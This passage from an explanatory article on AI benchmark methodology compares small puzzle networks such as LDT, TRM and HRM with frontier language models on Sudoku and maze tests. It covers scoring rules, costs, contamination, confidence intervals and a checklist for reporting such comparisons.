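| TRM | 91.9% | 84.5% |

HRM is close behind TRM under one scoring rule and far behind under the other, probably because of augmentation. This HRM was trained on rotated and mirrored mazes, while TRM was not. If the program that produced the stored routes always tried directions in the same order, a network could learn to predict which of the shortest routes was stored. Rotating the mazes would remove that pattern. This would also explain how the original HRM, trained without augmentation, could score 74.5%.

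A language model would score very badly under the stricter rule, which accepts only the route stored in the dataset, because it can't know which route that is. Davis and colleagues accepted any shortest route from the frontier models in October. If the 2025 tests accepted only the stored route, the language models' scores of zero on mazes were almost guaranteed.

### Choosing copies, repeating attempts and reproducing results

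Luck also raises the maze scores, because Davis and colleagues reported whichever saved copy of a network did best on the test mazes. For LDT, they chose from 20 copies per run.

If 20 copies all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best score on 1,000 mazes would be about 91.8% on average. Copies of the same network tend to fail on the same mazes, so the effect of luck is probably smaller. This effect is far too small to explain LDT's lead over the frontier models, but it could change the ranking of two small networks with similar scores.

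Small networks also often get more attempts than frontier models. HRM solves a Sudoku in one run, but on ARC it combines answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. LDT's parallel search solves about a quarter of the test Sudokus in its first round and all but 0.0025% within 10,000 rounds. The frontier models each gave one answer per puzzle, though their reasoning may have included many guesses.

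LDT's repeated attempts are legitimate because it chooses its final answer without seeing the solution. The last column of the Qwen table instead counts a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, so someone has to recognise the correct one. For Sudoku, a short program can do this by checking the rules. A tester could therefore give a frontier model several attempts and a checker, as long as the reported cost includes every attempt.

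Retraining a network doesn't always reproduce its published score. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 87.4% for TRM on Sudoku-Extreme, but a public reproduction by alphaXiv scored 79.5% when Davis and colleagues tested it on 10,000 puzzles. That sample is large enough to rule out an unlucky choice of puzzles, but the random starting weights or the point at which training stopped could explain the gap. HRM's released network scored 55.4%, almost the same as the published 55.0%.

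The 8-point gap between the original TRM result and the weaker reproduction is larger than many of the differences researchers use to rank these networks, though one reproduction doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. The gap also affects the comparison with frontier models, because the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's Sudoku score reaches about 79%, which is clearly below the original 87.4% but only just below the reproduced 79.5%.

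### What a solution costs

Small networks are very cheap to run, but someone has to train them first. If training costs F, each puzzle then costs u to solve, and a frontier model charges p per puzzle, the small network becomes cheaper after

n = F / (p − u)

puzzles. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour for the processor, LDT's 13 minutes of Sudoku training cost about $1.10, less than GPT-6 Astra's price for a single puzzle. LDT then needed an average of 0.042 seconds per puzzle. Training LDT and running it on all 422,786 test puzzles would cost about $26, compared with roughly $600,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

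The comparison on Snowflake Sudoku is less one-sided. Training LDT took just under an hour and cost about $5, while GPT-6 Astra cost $0.13 per puzzle and GPT-6.1 Sol $0.03. LDT would become cheaper than Astra after about 40 puzzles and cheaper than Sol after about 170. It also needs 1,000 solved examples, which someone has to produce. For a dozen puzzles of a new kind, either frontier model is cheaper.

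These figures leave out the cost of designing LDT and of any failed experiments. The frontier models' prices may cover part of their development costs and some profit as well as computing. Price per attempt also understates the price of a solved puzzle when models often fail. Dividing it by the success rate gives about $2.09 per solved Sudoku for GPT-6 Astra, $1.89 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which solved the fewest.

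Comparisons between small networks also depend on whether training is measured in arithmetic operations or in time. Davis and colleagues estimate that training HRM on Sudoku takes 78 times as many operations as training LDT but only about four times as long, because LDT leaves most of the processor's capacity unused. Once trained, LDT is slower than HRM, which takes 0.014 seconds per puzzle.

#### Conventional solvers

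Ordinary programs can solve all of these puzzles. Wang and colleagues had the Sudoku solver tdoku available but did not include it in their comparison. A breadth-first search, which explores a maze outwards from the start one step at a time, always finds a shortest route. Waugh used a constraint solver to confirm that each of 62,231 logic puzzles has exactly one solution, and Davis and colleagues did much the same for Snowflake Sudoku. Solvers have an advantage on such benchmarks because the researchers kept only puzzles that a solver could solve.

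Including a conventional solver in the results makes clear that solving ordinary Sudokus isn't the achievement, since computers have long done so by search. Sakana AI (2025) made this point when it released a benchmark of Sudokus with unusual extra rules. The company wanted to test whether a model could understand new rules and find the key insight as a person would.

The systems also need different things from people. A programmer builds the rules into a conventional solver, a small network learns from solved puzzles, and a frontier model reads the rules in a prompt. LDT's near-perfect Sudoku score is therefore most interesting for showing how much a network can learn from a few examples, and the frontier models' success on Snowflake Sudoku for showing that they can apply rules they have just read.

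## How to report a comparison

Much of the uncertainty about the published comparisons comes from details that the researchers probably had but didn't publish. A complete report needs about a dozen lines to cover such details. For example, if Davis and colleagues had included a line about reasoning effort in their account of the April 2026 test, readers would know whether the models that scored zero could write out any working.

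### The models and the test set

A report should give each model's exact version, the company that ran it and the dates of the test. A name such as "GPT-6 Astra" isn't enough, because a developer can update a model without renaming it. A company that hosts another developer's model may also run it with rounded parameters or a lower limit on text length, which can lower its scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to record the provider and to investigate any large difference from published scores.

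Readers also need to know who produced each score. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that four AI companies published with new models in early September 2026. Many of the competitors' scores came from leaderboards or other companies' announcements. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. A gap that large probably comes from different tools, limits or scoring. Later publications similarly reused the zeros from the HRM paper.

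A report should give the model's training cutoff next to the test set's publication date, because readers need both to work out whether the puzzles could have been in the training data. If the developer gives no cutoff, the report should list it as "unknown". The report should also trace the puzzles to their origin, because some benchmarks, such as Sudoku-Extreme, are newer than the puzzles they contain.

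If a report says only that the researchers "removed duplicates", they could have deleted just the exact text matches and missed relabelled or rearranged Sudokus. The report should state which transformations the check covered, which two sets it compared and how many matches it found. It should also describe the small model's training, including the training puzzles, the augmentation and any use of test puzzles to choose between saved copies of the model. It should cover the frontier model's training too, though it will usually have to list those details as "unknown".

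### The conditions and the outcomes

Tools, reasoning effort and limits on tokens and time can matter more than the choice of model, as Waugh's tests with and without reasoning showed. The report should print the full prompt and explain how the testers chose it. The International Network recommends trying prompts on one group of problems and reporting results on another, because tuning a prompt on the test problems tends to inflate the score.

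Reporting the score and number of puzzles for each difficulty tier lets readers compare tests with different mixes of easy and hard puzzles. Wrong, malformed and missing answers need separate counts that add up to the number of unsolved puzzles. Readers can then decide how to treat provider errors.

A report should state what a cost figure covers. ARC Prize did this well when it tested HRM. The run on 100 hidden tasks cost $148.50, which ARC Prize explains is fairly high because it includes training. It also says that the ARC-AGI-2 run went 35 minutes over the 12-hour limit, and that it accepted the result because its own optional additions had taken about 50 minutes.

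### How much a small sample can show

A score on 50 or 200 puzzles estimates how the model would do on many more puzzles of the same kind. The AAIMES Network's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right isn't clearly better.

For a model that fails all 200 puzzles, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate p is about 1.5%, which comes from solving

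(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

The April models would probably have solved at most 1.5% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles under the same settings, but they might have solved far more under different settings.

For other scores, the Wilson interval works well on small samples. If a model solves a share p of n puzzles, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. These are the intervals for some of the October 2026 results:

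| Model and test | Solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Sudoku-Extreme | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sudoku-Extreme | 27 of 50 | 54% | 40% to 67% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Sudoku-Extreme | 22 of 50 | 44% | 31% to 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard Snowflake Sudoku | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width for a score of 50 out of 50 or 0 out of 200. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues against using such formulas on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because they usually make the results look much more certain than they are.

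All of these intervals account only for chance in which puzzles the tester drew, not for contamination, a bad prompt or a fault in the service. Repeated attempts at the same puzzles are no substitute for more puzzles. If a model either always or never solves a given puzzle, four attempts at each of 50 puzzles provide no more information than one attempt at each. Treating them as 200 independent results would make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

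### Comparing models puzzle by puzzle

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol overlap slightly, but that doesn't settle whether Astra is better. Both models attempted the same 50 puzzles. Those that both solved, or both failed, don't help to separate them, so the comparison depends on the puzzles that only one of them solved. Davis and colleagues give only the totals, which fit very different patterns:

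| Possible pattern | Only Astra solved | Only Sol solved | Both solved | Neither solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 12 | 0 | 22 | 16 | 0.0005 |
| Least agreement | 28 | 16 | 6 | 0 | about 0.10 |

If the two models were equally good, each puzzle that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss between them. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A split of 12 to 0 would be strong evidence that Astra is better, while 28 to 16 could easily be luck. The actual split is probably closer to 12 to 0, since a puzzle that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Publishing both models' results on each puzzle would show the exact split.

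Davis and colleagues pair results by puzzle when they compare versions of their own network. Two versions with different rules for choosing digits during training scored 99.9% and 99.7%. The difference over 12,288 paired attempts was 0.19 percentage points (95% interval 0.09 to 0.29).

Testers should run small networks on the same puzzles that the frontier model attempts. This hardly matters for LDT, which almost certainly solved all 50 puzzles. A split of 16 to 0 against GPT-6 Astra would happen by chance about once in 33,000 tests. It matters more for TRM, whose reproduced score is much closer to Astra's.

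If many models have answered the same questions, a statistical model can also account for how hard each question is. NIST, the US standards institute, tried this with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

### A specimen report

The table below reports the comparison between LDT and GPT-6 Astra on Sudoku-Extreme. "Not stated" marks details missing from Davis and colleagues' published account.

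| Item | LDT | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 800,000 parameters, 4,000 training steps, three trained copies | Exact version not stated |
| Provider and test date | The researchers; date not stated | OpenRouter, October 2026; exact dates not stated |
| Training cutoff | Not applicable: fixed set of training puzzles | Not stated |
| Test puzzles | All 422,786 | The first 50 in a fixed order |
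| Publication date of the puzzles | Not stated (online by late 2024) | Not stated (online by late 2024) |
| Equivalents removed from training data | Yes, by Wang and colleagues | Unknown |
| Training on Sudoku | 1,000 puzzles, with augmentation | Unknown |
| Tools | Built-in search procedure | Not stated |
| Effort and limits | 64 parallel attempts, up to 1,000 rounds | "High" effort, 100,000 output tokens, one hour |
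| Solved | 99.988% | 34 of 50 (68%; interval 54% to 79%) |
| Wrong answers | 4 in 1.27 million attempts | At least 4 |
| No answer | About 0.012% | At least 6, from provider errors |
| Failures without a stated cause | None | 6 |
| Scores by tier | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result for each puzzle | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cost | 13 minutes of training on one processor; price not stated | $1.42 per puzzle |

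If GPT-6 Astra's six unexplained failures were puzzles it never answered, it was right on 34 of the 38 it did answer, or 89%, compared with 77% if all six were wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 also has six unexplained failures, and GPT-6.1 Sol has five. Davis and colleagues mention that the models changed some of the given digits in a few answers, but they don't count these cases for each model.

### Three conclusions from the same results

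This conclusion is too strong:

> A network with 800,000 parameters reasons better than GPT-6 Astra.

The results cover only one kind of puzzle, and the two models didn't have comparable training or help. The evidence supports a longer and duller conclusion:

> In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of 50 public Sudoku-Extreme puzzles (68%, 95% interval 54% to 79%) at high reasoning effort, with limits of 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle. Six of the 16 failures were provider errors. LDT, which had been trained on 1,000 other puzzles from the same collection, solved 99.99% of all 422,786 test puzzles. LDT was more accurate on this benchmark under these conditions.

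To say anything about new puzzles, the researchers would also have to deal with the unknown exposure:

> These puzzles and their solutions were online before the test, and no public information shows whether GPT-6 Astra trained on them. Its 68% score may therefore overstate its accuracy on unseen puzzles of the same difficulty. This does not weaken the evidence for LDT's lead, because training on the puzzles would normally have raised GPT-6 Astra's score.

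If GPT-6 Astra had won, the researchers would have to cut the last sentence. They would also have to restrict their conclusion to the public puzzles unless they could put an upper limit on the leak.

### How much evidence each wording needs

The wording of a claim should depend on the evidence behind it. Each claim in this table needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
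|---|---|
| "Solves these public puzzles" | A score with its interval and the test conditions |
| "Solves unseen puzzles of this difficulty" | The same for puzzles that the model can't have trained on, rated on the same difficulty scale |
| "Reasons better" | Results on several kinds of unseen puzzle, with comparable training and help for both models, and evidence of how each reached its answers |

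A comparison may need different wording for each model. A report can say that LDT solves unseen puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme's difficulty, because its training set contained no equivalents of the test puzzles. For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence supports only the claim about public puzzles. On newly generated Snowflake Sudoku, the evidence supports the claim about unseen puzzles for both models.

The claim that one model "reasons better" than another is much harder to establish. Nwadike and colleagues argue that correct answers aren't enough, because a model can produce them from memory or familiar patterns. They propose checking whether the model's written steps are valid and whether they reflect how it actually reached the answer. That is difficult with a closed model whose working is hidden, and a small network produces no written steps to check.

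LDT is easier to inspect than most small networks because it crosses out digits one step at a time, and a program can check every deletion against the solution. In a version with half the usual training, 1.76% of the digits it deleted belonged in the solution. Some of those deletions came after a wrong guess, so the figure isn't a pure error rate. Davis and colleagues give no comparable figure for the frontier models, so there is no basis for comparing how the two kinds of model reason.

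### Published guidance

Most of these items appear somewhere in guidance from 2025 and 2026. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. Developers should also state which results would show that a model has or lacks the capability. Puzzle researchers could do the same, since an unwelcome result is harder to explain away when they have named it in advance.

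In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide to running and reporting benchmark tests. The International Network's July guidance builds on that draft. It covers settings and logs in detail but contamination only briefly, mainly as a reason to choose benchmarks with private questions or answers.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, offer a much fuller contamination statement. Their form lists five routes by which a model can get help with the answers, and the tester marks each one "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" needs a reason: outsiders can't check, the tester could have checked but didn't, or someone knows and is keeping it confidential. For GPT-6 Astra on Sudoku-Extreme, the form might look like this:

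| Route | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test items themselves | Unknown | Outsiders can't search the training data |
| The source material behind them | Not controlled | The puzzles came from lists already online |
| Later events that reveal the answer | Not applicable | A Sudoku's solution doesn't depend on events |
| Many items of the same pattern | Unknown | Nobody tested altered versions of these puzzles |
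| Answers found during the test | Unknown | The published account doesn't mention tools |

The form relies on testers to report accurately, and its categories are harder to apply than they look. Two outsiders used a related manual to classify what 29 documents disclosed. Their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some scores were low because certain disclosures are rare, but the two also disagreed about when the category for contamination through answers found during the test applied at all.

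Few publications meet even the simpler requirements. Of the 38 documents that Angulo and colleagues audited, 13% fully reported how the testers ran the model, 5% fully reported controls against leaked test items, and none addressed all five routes. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

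### When the developer discloses nothing

Even when a model is closed, the tester can report most of the items, because the tester chooses or can observe the test date, prompt, tools, limits, outcomes and cost. If the developer hasn't disclosed the training data, the tester can enter "unknown", as long as the conclusion takes that into account.

Developers can also report the overlap between their training data and a test set without releasing the data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found nine with enough public information to judge this overlap. Four had open training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had published overlap statistics and the method used to calculate them.

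Independent tests on secret problems are another partial solution. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST planned to begin testing models on blind data in summer 2026. Participation is voluntary and open to any model that works with the programme's interface and meets its criteria. NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks. Blind data don't prevent task contamination either.

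### Fresh tests that others can repeat

Fresh tests cost little by research standards. At October's prices, testing a model on 200 Sudokus would cost about $284 for GPT-6 Astra, $204 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $38 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Generating the puzzles is cheap by comparison, although the generator has to discard many easy ones to match the difficulty of Sudoku-Extreme.

A more serious objection is that nobody can repeat a test on secret puzzles. Generated puzzles largely avoid this problem, because the same program always produces the same puzzles from the same seed, the number that determines its random choices. The tester can keep the seed secret until the test is over:

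1. Publish the generator, the difficulty tiers, the prompt and the scoring program.
2. Choose a long random seed and publish only its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the seed.
3. Run every model on the same puzzles.
4. Publish the seed, the puzzles and every answer.

Anyone can then regenerate the puzzles, score the answers again and use the hash to confirm that the tester didn't change the seed. The seed has to be long because someone could find a short one by trying every possibility. A tester could still try several seeds in private and announce only the most favourable. To rule that out, the tester can combine the seed with a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of a lottery draw on a named future date.

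Once the seed used to generate the puzzles is public, later models may train on them, so each round of testing needs a new seed. Testing the same small network with middling scores in each round can show whether the difficulty has changed.

Angulo and colleagues expect publishing the generator to reduce contamination from similar items as well as from leaked ones, but it gives developers an unlimited supply of practice puzzles. A tester who wants to know how models handle an unfamiliar game should also keep the generator secret until after the first test.

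Handwritten puzzles such as the ARC tasks have no seed to withhold. For these, the AAIMES Network suggests publishing some of the problems and keeping the rest secret to check the public score. The secret share has to be large, because developers can use the published problems to generate similar ones for training.
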